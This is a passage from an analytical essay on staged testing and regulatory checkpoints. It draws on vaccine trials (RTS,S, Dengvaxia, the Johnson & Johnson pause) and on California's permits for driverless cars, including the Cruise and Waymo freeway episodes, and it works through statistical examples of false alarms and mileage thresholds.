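In the example, the second period stands for the whole future and counts for less than the first. If it stood for ten years, each worth 0.9 times the year before, then under irreversible adoption the pilot with a 10 per cent chance of exposing harm would be worth +0.28 instead of −0.04. A small chance of avoiding a long-lasting mistake can justify a poor pilot. The regulator could also run the pilot for longer or run several in a row. Gans notes that with more periods, a pessimistic regulator might start small and gain confidence over several rounds.

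The example also assumes that a safe technology is certain to deliver its benefit at full scale. Suppose instead that the benefit may never come, as with Programme B, and that the pilot can't reveal this. If adoption is irreversible, the good pilot is then worthwhile only if the benefit is at least 67 per cent likely to be real. Better monitoring of harm would lower that figure but would not remove the need for evidence about the benefit.

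The pilot in this example also never raises a false alarm. False alarms are especially likely with technologies whose harms come early, because engineers may later fix faults that look permanent in a pilot. If the good pilot also had a 37 per cent chance of making a safe technology look unsafe, it would be worth nothing when adoption is irreversible. A regulator therefore needs to know both whether a harm happened and whether it is likely to persist.

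The table's largest omission may be that reversibility depends on scale. It treats adoption as reversible or irreversible whatever its size, but a regulator can usually end a pilot with a few hundred users more easily than a service that millions rely on. If the pilot is reversible and the full launch is not, the relevant comparison is between +0.31 for a good pilot and 0 for launching at once. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue for limiting the speed of expansion out of the same concern, because there is less to regret if a technology is still small when bad news arrives.

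## Checkpoints in vaccine introduction

Before licensing, a vaccine goes through three phases of successively larger trials, which researchers use to answer different questions. In phase 1, they give the vaccine to a few healthy adults to see whether it is safe enough to keep testing and whether it provokes an immune response. In phase 2, they compare doses and schedules and begin to include the people who will eventually need the vaccine. Phase 3 is a large trial of whether vaccinated people fall ill less often than people who get a placebo or an unrelated vaccine. After licensing, researchers use phase 4 studies to look for harms that are rarer or slower to appear.

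The malaria vaccine RTS,S, made by GSK, took about 17 years to get through the first three phases of clinical trials. Works in Progress' *Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner* describes a 1998 field trial with 300 Gambian men, in which the vaccine reduced the risk of infection by 34 per cent over four months. Researchers then tested it in progressively younger groups, from children aged 6 to 11 down to infants, as a precaution against side effects. The phase 3 trial ran from 2009 to 2014 and enrolled 15,459 infants and young children in seven African countries.

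The company developing a vaccine decides whether to pay for the next trial phase, and regulators and ethics committees decide whether to allow it. During a phase 3 trial, the company and the doctors usually don't know who has received the vaccine. An independent data and safety monitoring board can see each group's results as they come in and advise the company to stop the trial.

### Why frequent checks raise false alarms

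An interim analysis examines a trial's results before the trial is finished. It allows a board to stop the trial early if the vaccine is harmful, or if it works so well that the control group should get it too. But each additional analysis increases the risk that chance variation in the data will mislead the board.

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. (This probability is the *p*-value.) If a vaccine does nothing at all, a single test therefore has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Five tests on separate sets of data would have a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent, chance of at least one. Interim analyses reuse the earlier data, so the chance rises more slowly. The statistician Stuart Pocock gave these figures in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978):

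| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

A regulator who tested a technology's accident figures every month for 20 months, and suspended it whenever *p* fell below 0.05, would have about a one in four chance of acting on a false alarm.

Researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares three sets of thresholds, known as stopping boundaries. With five evenly spaced looks, each set keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5 per cent.

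| Look | Pocock: stop if *p* is below | Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.041 |

Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule with five looks at the data, the difference between the groups, measured in standard errors, must exceed 2.04 × √(5/*k*) at look *k*. This threshold falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last. Early results have to be very strong, but the final test is almost as easy to pass as it would be without the earlier looks.

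Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop a trial early, but researchers have to plan for about 23 per cent more people than in a trial with a single test to have the same 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires only about 3 per cent more. Newer methods, called alpha spending, let researchers divide the 5 per cent risk of a false positive over the trial, so they don't have to space their looks at the data evenly.

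A strict boundary also delays the response to a real harm, so boards often accept weaker evidence for stopping when the danger is serious. Some trials also have a futility boundary, for stopping when the treatment is unlikely to prove useful. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* advises researchers to specify all such boundaries before a trial starts. A futility boundary would have stopped Programme B after its pilot, but it would also have stopped Programme A.

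### Three warning signs in a malaria trial

In the phase 3 trial of RTS,S, four doses reduced malaria by 36 per cent over about four years among children given their first dose at 5 to 17 months old. But Guerra Mendoza, Garric and colleagues (2019), in *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children*, reported more meningitis and cerebral malaria (a dangerous form that affects the brain), and more deaths among girls.

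| Children aged 5–17 months at first dose | Four doses of RTS,S | Three doses | Other vaccines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of children | 2,976 | 2,972 | 2,974 |
| Meningitis cases | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Cerebral malaria cases | 19 | 24 | 10 |
| Girls who died | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Boys who died | 1.7% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

If the vaccine had no effect on meningitis, each of the 22 cases would have had a one in three chance of being in the control group, and the probability of at most one being there would be about 0.16 per cent. But the trial tracked many illnesses. If researchers compare 100 unrelated conditions, they have about a 15 per cent chance of finding at least one imbalance this large even if the vaccine affects none of them.

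There were other reasons to suspect chance. WHO's *Full evidence report on the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine* (2021) notes that the meningitis cases had several causes and no clear link to the timing of the doses, and that most came from two of the 11 trial sites. Infants who started the vaccine at 6 to 12 weeks had no excess of meningitis or cerebral malaria. Researchers had found the other two signals only by re-examining the data after the trial.

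European regulators gave RTS,S a favourable opinion in July 2015, but WHO's advisers wanted more evidence and asked for three to five large pilots. They mainly wanted to know whether health services could get a fourth dose to children 18 months after the third, since children who missed it had no overall reduction in severe malaria (WHO, 2015). Other researchers were more worried about safety. Klein, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *RTS,S Malaria Vaccine and Increased Mortality in Girls*, pointed out that the vaccine had not reduced deaths overall.

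### The pilots in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi

Malaria vaccination began in Malawi and Ghana in April 2019 and in Kenya that September. WHO's *Highlights from the Meeting of the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts (SAGE)* (2019) describes a two-step checkpoint that its immunisation advisers endorsed in April 2019. WHO could recommend wider use after about 24 months if the safety signals were resolved and the trend in severe malaria or deaths was consistent with a benefit. It could then refine the advice with the final results, expected about 50 months after the last country started.

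The first step did not require high coverage, even of the fourth dose, although fourth-dose coverage had been the main question in 2015. WHO's rubella policy at the time did require high coverage. Newer studies had suggested that three doses were also beneficial, and new vaccines take time to reach high coverage. The change to the test was major, but WHO's advisers made it before they had any pilot results.

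*Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) describes how the three countries divided their pilot regions into 158 areas, each with about 4,000 births a year, and randomly chose half to start vaccinating in 2019 and the rest to start later. Statisticians first listed allocations that balanced the two groups for malaria, vaccination rates and access to clinics. A community representative in each country then picked one allocation at random.

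The researchers calculated in advance how many cases they would need to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting each safety signal if it was as large as in the phase 3 trial. They allowed for some children in the vaccinating areas missing the vaccine and some in the comparison areas getting it.

The RTS,S malaria vaccine programme also had to build much of its surveillance. It trained staff at 18 hospitals to diagnose meningitis and cerebral malaria, and a network of 26,000 local people reported child deaths. Schellenberg, Hamel and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme* that ordinary side-effect reports would have been misleading. Children got most of their RTS,S doses at ages when no other vaccines were scheduled, so doctors might have reported coincidental illnesses as side effects in the vaccinating areas but not reported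 the same illnesses elsewhere. An independent board reviewed the data every six months, but the main safety analysis was planned for 24 months in.

### What the pilots found

By April 2021, about 650,000 children had received at least one dose. Asante and colleagues compared the vaccinating areas with the others, and a ratio of 1 means no difference:

| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
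|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.63 | 0.22–1.79 |
| Cerebral malaria | 1.03 | 0.61–1.74 |
| Effect on girls' deaths relative to boys' | 1.03 | 0.88–1.21 |
| Severe malaria | 0.68 | 0.49–0.95 |
| Deaths, excluding injuries | 0.91 | 0.82–1.00 |

The meningitis result is strong evidence against a danger as large as the phase 3 trial had suggested. In that trial, the meningitis rate was about ten times as high among vaccinated children as in the control group. If only half the children in the vaccinating areas had received the vaccine, a tenfold risk would still have raised the number of cases there more than fivefold. But there were only 53 cases among eligible children across both sets of areas, too few to rule out a doubling of the risk. The researchers acknowledged more uncertainty about cerebral malaria, for which their data did not rule out the increase seen in the trial.

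The board concluded that the pilots had not reproduced any of the three signals. On 6 October 2021, WHO (2021) recommended the vaccine for children in regions with moderate to high malaria transmission. The reduction in deaths was still uncertain, but the checkpoint required only a trend consistent with a benefit.

The evaluation continued for 46 months in all and published its main mortality results in 2026. To allow for existing differences between areas, the researchers used children who were too old or too young for the vaccine as a baseline. In the vaccinating areas, 5,576 children eligible for three doses died, compared with 7,534 who were not eligible. The comparison areas had 6,152 and 7,044 deaths. The simple calculation is

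(5,576 / 7,534) ÷ (6,152 / 7,044) = 0.740 ÷ 0.873 = 0.85.

The published ratio is 0.87 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.77 to 0.97). The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Expert comment* describes this as about one in eight deaths prevented, although only around 70 per cent of eligible children had received three doses and 40 per cent the fourth.

### Did the pilots take too long?

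Works in Progress criticises WHO for holding back a vaccine that European regulators had already judged acceptable. Three and a half years passed between the advisers' request for pilots and the first vaccinations, while the organisers raised money and hired staff. GSK put manufacturing on hold.

The models in WHO's evidence report predicted that four doses would prevent 200 to 700 deaths per 100,000 children vaccinated. If countries could have vaccinated a million children a year during those three and a half years, they would eventually have prevented 7,000 to 24,500 deaths. Medical Brief reports that the pilots prevented 993 deaths, or about 930 per million children who received three doses. At that lower rate, the delay would have led to about 3,300 deaths, though this is probably an underestimate because many children in the pilots had been vaccinated too recently to get the full benefit.

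The danger of going ahead was also large. Across both age groups in the phase 3 trial, 2.4 per cent of girls who received RTS,S died, compared with 1.3 per cent of girls who did not. If the vaccine had caused that difference, vaccinating a million girls would have led to about 11,000 extra deaths, more than the highest estimate of the lives it would save. WHO had good reasons to doubt that the effect was real, but existing studies could not settle the question. The pilots settled it and also showed for the first time that routine use of the vaccine reduced child deaths.

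The criticism is therefore much stronger for the years before vaccination than for the two years of safety monitoring, because the preparations produced no evidence about the vaccine's effects. Funders could have shortened the wait by planning and paying for follow-up studies during the phase 3 trial. They could also have paid GSK to keep production going. After WHO recommended the vaccine, Asante and colleagues cited forecasts that supply would fall far short of demand for four to six years. A second malaria vaccine has since eased the shortage, and 25 African countries now have malaria vaccination programmes.

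### Dengvaxia and the children who had never had dengue

People can catch dengue more than once because the virus has four types, and a second infection tends to be more dangerous than the first. Sanofi Pasteur's vaccine Dengvaxia protects people who have already had dengue. In someone who has not, it can act like a silent first infection, so their first real infection may be as severe as a second one.

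The company tested the vaccine in about 35,000 children but took blood samples before vaccination from only a minority. Researchers therefore did not know, for most of the vaccinated children who later went to hospital, whether they had had dengue before vaccination. In the third year, vaccinated children aged 2 to 5 were about seven times as likely as unvaccinated ones to go to hospital with dengue. Regulators licensed the vaccine only for people aged 9 and over, who were more likely to have had the disease.

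In 2016 WHO advised countries to consider Dengvaxia only for places where at least 70 per cent of the target age group had already had dengue. The Philippines had begun vaccinating schoolchildren that April, shortly before WHO's advisers met. According to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, about 830,000 Filipino children received the vaccine. If 85 per cent of them had already had dengue, the programme met WHO's condition but included about 125,000 children who had never had the disease.

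In November 2017 Sanofi announced a new analysis of its trials, which used a new antibody test on stored blood to work out which children had already had dengue. Among children aged 9 to 16 who had not had it, vaccination raised the risk of hospitalisation with dengue by about 40 per cent over five years and more than doubled the risk of severe dengue. Both estimates were very uncertain. *Dengue Vaccine* (2021), the recommendations of a US advisory committee, gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.68 for the relative risk of hospitalisation. But the pattern among younger children and the likely mechanism both supported the finding.

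The harm was also slow to appear. For children without a previous infection, the committee reports a relative risk of 0.77 in the first two years, rising to 2.64 in the third. A checkpoint after 24 months, like the one for the malaria vaccine, would probably have missed it.

### Why the 70 per cent condition did not protect them

WHO's condition limited the share of vaccinated children who were at risk, but it did not identify which children they were. The table illustrates this for 100,000 children, using the relative risks from the Philippine estimate and assuming that 1 per cent of unvaccinated children with no previous infection would go to hospital with dengue over five years. For simplicity, the risks are the same in every row.

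| Already had dengue | Hospital cases prevented | Hospital cases caused |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 688 | 220 |
| 70% | 963 | 132 |
| 85% | 1,170 | 66 |
| 95% | 1,307 | 22 |

By these figures, vaccination would reduce hospital cases overall even if only a quarter of children had already had dengue. Requiring 70 per cent is very cautious if the aim is to help the population on average, but even 95 per cent is too low if the aim is to avoid harming any group.

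Researchers had partly foreseen the harm from Dengvaxia. *The Long-Term Safety, Public Health Impact, and Cost-Effectiveness of Routine Vaccination* (2016) compared several models of the vaccine and predicted that, where dengue was less common, vaccination would lead to more hospital cases among children without a previous infection. *The Impact of the Newly Licensed Dengue Vaccine in Endemic Countries* also examined the danger to these children. But officials lacked a confirmed estimate of the harm and a practical way to find the children at risk.

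The Philippines suspended its Dengvaxia programme in December 2017. In 2018 WHO advised countries to test people before vaccination and vaccinate only those with evidence of a past dengue infection. American regulators required laboratory confirmation of a past infection when they approved the vaccine in 2019.

Testing before vaccination reduces the vaccine's benefits as well as its harms. Suppose a test correctly identifies 75 per cent of children who have had dengue and 98 per cent of those who have not. In the population where 85 per cent have had it, testing first would reduce the number of hospital cases caused from 66 to about 1, but the number prevented would fall from 1,170 to 877. The programme would do less good overall because it would turn away a quarter of the children it could help. A government that tests first has decided that causing a hospital case is worse than failing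 to prevent one.

The episode also damaged trust in other vaccines. In surveys by Heidi Larson and colleagues, the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82 per cent in 2015 to 21 per cent in 2018. Other events may have contributed, but a fall that large is hard to explain without Dengvaxia.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause

American officials reacted much faster to a possible harm from Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. On 13 April 2021 they recommended a pause after six women, out of more than 6.8 million people vaccinated, developed the same clotting disorder that doctors had linked to AstraZeneca's vaccine. One of the women had died. They lifted the pause on 23 April, and by then had confirmed 15 cases among about 8 million doses.

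The number of cases rose partly because doctors now knew what to look for. The pause also gave officials time to warn doctors against treating the clots with heparin, a standard drug that could make this condition worse. Officials learned that the risk was concentrated among women under 50, who had about seven cases per million doses. Use then resumed for all adults, with a warning. American regulators restricted the vaccine in May 2022, after 60 cases and nine deaths.

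Ten days without this vaccine did little direct harm, because it made up less than 5 per cent of the country's Covid-19 vaccinations and people could get Pfizer's or Moderna's instead. Parents waiting for RTS,S, by contrast, had no other malaria vaccine for their children.

Critics feared that the pause would put people off vaccination altogether, and the fall in daily vaccinations from mid-April is weak evidence that it did. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* notes that supply was outpacing demand less than six months after the first Covid-19 vaccines arrived, so daily vaccinations would probably have fallen anyway. The pause also applied to the whole country at once, which left no unaffected states for comparison.

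The pause probably hurt confidence in Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF later that month, 46 per cent of adults were confident that it was safe, compared with 69 per cent for Pfizer's and for Moderna's. Some of that gap may have existed before the pause. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, found gaps in how well unvaccinated people understood the official messages. They estimated changes in hesitancy by asking people how they would have felt in other circumstances, which is less reliable than surveying the same people before and after.

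### How AI differs

A vaccine manufacturer has to make the same product in every batch and needs permission for significant changes, so evidence from a trial still applies to the doses people receive later. An AI developer may change a model every few weeks, or connect it to new tools that make old tests less relevant.

Vaccine researchers can also define most of their outcomes before they start, such as whether a child has confirmed meningitis. This is harder for a general-purpose AI model, because people use it for thousands of tasks and its harms may include fraud, bad medical advice or dependence, which have no common definition or unit.

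Many countries already have disease registries and vaccination records that cover both vaccinated and unvaccinated people. For AI, much of the evidence about use is in the developer's logs, and nobody keeps a comparable record of people who don't use it. In the malaria pilots, health authorities built a monitoring system where the existing one was too weak, but they had a short list of harms to look for and two years to find them.

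## Permits for driverless cars

Staged testing suits driverless cars better than AI models but less well than vaccines. Companies often change the cars' software, but regulators can define a crash, an injury or a blocked street in advance, and they already know roughly how often human drivers cause them.

### Two regulators and three steps

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

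The DMV issues permits in a fixed order: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Each deployment permit covers an *operational design domain*, the places and conditions in which the car is designed to drive, and the company must get approval before it enlarges the area. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains how the two regulators divide the work. For driverless service, the DMV regulates how the car drives, while the CPUC reviews a "passenger safety plan", which covers matters such as how riders find the right car and how they reach a person if something goes wrong.

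The DMV's April 2026 rules require a safety case as well as 50,000 test miles per phase (500,000 for heavy vehicles). According to Covington, the safety case must address at least 14 areas, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to assess it. Companies must report miles driven, system failures, hard braking and immobilised cars. Reporting immobilised cars should help with disputes like the one in 2023, when Cruise and Waymo counted only those that somebody had to retrieve.

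The California DMV can restrict a fleet. Local emergency officials can order cars out of an area, and the DMV gives companies two minutes to direct their fleets to leave.

A company needs a modified permit to make any of seven kinds of change, such as operating on different days, which brings further mileage and safety-case requirements. This is sensible because miles driven under old conditions may reveal little about new ones. But the final decision is less precise than the steps before it. The DMV must be satisfied that a car "does not pose an unreasonable risk", and Covington points out that the rules do not define the phrase.

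### What 50,000 miles can screen out

By the rule of three, a car that drives 50,000 miles without an injury crash could still have up to 60 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers have about 3.8 per million miles on the streets where Waymo operates. Showing that a car is no worse than a human driver would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. The table shows how likely cars of different quality are to drive each distance without one.

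| Injury crashes per million miles | Chance of none in 50,000 miles | Chance of none in 800,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (Waymo's reported rate) | 97% | 59% |
| 3.8 (human drivers) | 83% | 5% |
| 7.6 (twice the human rate) | 68% | Under 1% |
| 38 (ten times the human rate) | 15% | Almost zero |

A car twice as dangerous as a human driver would usually have a clean record after 50,000 miles. The first testing phase reveals even less about injuries, because the safety driver is there to prevent them.

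The heavy-vehicle requirement is no stricter relative to the human crash rate. Half a million miles without an injury crash gives an upper bound of 6 injury crashes per million miles, again about 15 times the human rate. American trucks have only about 0.4 per million miles, partly because they do so much of their driving on motorways.

The mileage gate helps find faults that occur more than about once every 17,000 miles. It would expose a car that often stalls, brakes for no reason or needs its safety driver to take over. It also adds little delay, since ten cars driving 200 miles a day would finish a phase in 25 days, and a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's does, would finish in about two hours.

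Raising the requirement to 800,000 miles would keep those ten cars in testing for more than a year. If the DMV also required a clean record, it would reject a car as good as Waymo's about four times in ten. It would do better to use the extra miles to compare the cars' crash rate with the human rate. No feasible test is long enough to make that comparison for deaths, so the DMV has to rely on the safety case before deployment and on its power to intervene afterwards.

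### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had passed every step of the earlier version of this permit process when the CPUC approved unrestricted commercial service on 10 August 2023. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

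On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the employees showed a video that ended with the first stop and did not mention the dragging, which officials learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the employees had meant to play the whole video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the end. The employees knew about the dragging and did not bring it up. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them"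 attitude toward regulators.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both the danger and the misrepresentation. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service everywhere, including in states that had not ordered it to. It then recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving a false report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

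General Motors stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension of Cruise's permits probably made this decision more likely, but one cannot separate its effect from those of Cruise's losses and Cruise's own decision to stop operating.

One crash is little evidence of how often a car will injure people, and a 50,000-mile test would be unlikely to include a pedestrian thrown into the car's path by another vehicle. But this crash exposed a fault that every Cruise car shared. A safety case that covered what the car does after it hits someone could have caught the fault earlier, since a developer can test this with simulations and dummies.

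The withheld information better explains a full suspension. The DMV had already tried limiting the fleet's size, but a regulator can set a sensible limit only if it knows what has gone wrong. If the company hides a fault, officials cannot tell which streets or speeds are still safe.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo opened its freeway service in stages. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* reports that employees and their guests had been taking freeway rides for more than a year when the public service began in November 2025. The public service started with passengers who had opted in to new features, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on Freeways in First for US* (2025).

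Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars entering construction zones the following spring. On two days in April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had made some changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

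Waymo updated all 3,871 affected cars in June. It told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, and passengers could take freeway rides again starting in late July. Phoenix was first, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Gizmodo quotes a company statement that the return would include "areas with construction", so Waymo was relying on the new software to handle the hazard that had caused the pause.

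The software did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, weaving slowly across every lane to hold back the traffic behind them.

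On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with officials to resume. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets. The cars could still use city streets in California, and Nusca reports that Waymo was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

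Waymo has since recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars. At the end of November it still had no final remedy for the freeway fault and was keeping the cars off freeways.

### How to tell whether a fix has worked

Waymo's crash record does not settle the disagreement with the DMV, because the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. The lack of injuries in the 11 incidents is only mildly reassuring. Even if all the incidents were independent, and several were not, that result would be compatible with an injury risk of up to about 24 per cent per incident.

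When Waymo returned to freeways in July, it was probably too early to know that the fix had worked. The recall report lists incidents on three separate days during about six months of public freeway service. A fault that appears once every two months on average has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the next two months, even if nobody has fixed it. Waymo would have needed about six months without an incident, at the same level of freeway use, to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen.

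A targeted test could be much faster. If cars with safety drivers approached 300 varied construction closures and never tried to enter one, the failure rate would probably be below 1 in 100. But a developer could pass the test by training the software on those closures, so someone other than the developer should choose them.

Waymo's fix for a school bus problem has come into doubt, as has its fix for construction zones. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing. Waymo had already installed a remedy. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most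 of the reported incidents happened after the remedy was in place.

The November order gives the DMV control over when the cars return. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. However, the public statements give no number of miles or closures that would be enough, so this checkpoint is looser than the one for the malaria vaccine.

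If Waymo's figures are right and its cars replace the same distance of human driving, they prevent about three injury crashes per million miles, or roughly a dozen a week across the country. Taking the cars off every street because of a freeway fault would have lost that benefit, which gives a partial restriction a clear advantage.

The restriction is based on the assumption that the fault is specific to freeways, which may be only partly true. Waymo's other November recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which happens on city streets. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that both faults come from difficulty with rules that police and road workers improvise and that human drivers understand from the situation. If so, keeping the cars off freeways prevents the most dangerous cases but doesn't fix the underlying problem.

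### An approval for 18 counties

Waymo received its largest approval yet between the two freeway pauses. On 14 August 2026, the CPUC allowed it to add 12 counties, including the new markets of Sacramento and San Diego, for a total of 18. R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026) cites a report that the approval covers freeways, rural roads, rain and fog, and that the only real exclusion is widespread snow or ice.

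For this approval, the CPUC's staff checked whether the passenger safety plan met existing requirements and did not reassess the cars' driving. The DMV had approved the larger area on 21 November 2025, a month before the San Francisco power cut and six months before the Bay Area construction incidents.

This left a gap in how objections about scale were handled. San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled Waymos could block its buses and trolley tracks, citing the power cut. CPUC staff replied that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that local control belonged in a separate rulemaking. They also asked Waymo how it would protect riders during a major disruption, and accepted its answer. But the DMV had approved the expansion before the power cut, and the later review could not reopen that decision.

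The procedure also becomes lighter as the service grows. The commissioners themselves ruled on Waymo's first driverless service, in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. For later expansions, staff handle the application as a technical matter unless someone asks the commissioners to review it. This suits a technology whose harms all appear early better than one with congestion and faults shared across a fleet.

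Waymo sets the pace and stages of its deployment within the limits of its state permit. Waymo (2026) told regulators that it may adjust where and how some or all of its cars operate at different times, and that it validates each new area before driverless service begins there.

### A federal cap and British pilots

The United States limits the number of some driverless vehicles, but the limit applies to exemptions from safety standards, not to driverless operation itself. Federal safety standards were written for cars with drivers, so a company that wants to leave out the steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12-month period. Waymo's cars have conventional controls, so the cap has not stopped it from running a larger fleet.

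In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the cap to 25,000 in the first year and 100,000 by the third, but the Senate did not pass it. A 2026 House proposal would raise the cap to 90,000.

If each car drove 1,000 miles a week, 2,500 of them would cover 130 million miles a year. That is plenty for measuring injury crashes, but showing that the cars were no worse than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death, which the fleet would need just over two years to drive. A fleet of 90,000 would cover that distance in about three weeks, but a serious fault could be present in all 90,000 cars before anyone had analysed the first month's data.

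The present cap is therefore too low for a successful design, and the proposed one is very high for an untested design. A cap that rose with evidence would avoid both problems. The 2017 bill would have raised the cap on a fixed schedule, rewarding companies for waiting whether or not their cars were safe.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a clearer safety standard than California's. The government expects the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027. Self-driving vehicles will then have to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, because crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest.

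In June 2025 the British government announced that it would bring forward small commercial pilots without safety drivers to spring 2026. The pilots use a separate permit for passenger services, which can last up to five years. A service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local taxi-licensing authority. California's CPUC declined to give cities a veto because it wanted to avoid a patchwork of local rules. The British system would have given San Diego's transit agency a stronger position, but it would also have strengthened a council that only wanted to protect its taxi drivers.

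Under the British Act, officials also consider whether a permit would improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers. Learning about a benefit is therefore a reason to allow a pilot, whereas most conditions on pilots concern harm.

### Are the permits too slow?

Companies and their supporters often complain that California's permits delay a technology that could save lives. The CPUC's letter gives dates for each of Waymo's applications, so readers can check at least half of the process for delays.

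| Waymo's request to the CPUC | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless service with fares | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Bay Area, including San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| Twelve more counties and a new vehicle | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

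Two of the four reviews took less than two months. The latest was slower, mostly because of the regulator. Its staff took 93 days to ask for more information and, after Waymo replied in 14 days, another 91 to decide. Waymo had also waited 68 days after the DMV's approval before applying. The R Street Institute, a frequent critic of Californian bureaucracy, still considered the decision fairly quick by the state's standards.

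The wait would have led to some avoidable injuries if Waymo had been ready to serve the new areas. It is unclear whether it was, because Waymo had announced no timetable when the DMV approved the expansion, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Reviewing the lessons of the power cut might have justified six months, but rechecking procedures for lost riders and unaccompanied children probably did not need that long.

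The complaint is stronger for lorries. California did not let companies test heavy driverless vehicles until April 2026, so firms based there took their lorries to Texas. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* describes Texas as the industry's centre and counts at least 26 states with less prescriptive rules. California now requires a million test miles before a heavy vehicle can enter driverless commercial service. Only 200,000 of those miles must be driven in the state, so California can use evidence from places that took the early risk.

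In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which did not require one. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators mainly blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. A permit might not have prevented Herzberg's death, since California also allowed testing with a safety driver, but it would have required Uber to report more about how its cars were performing.

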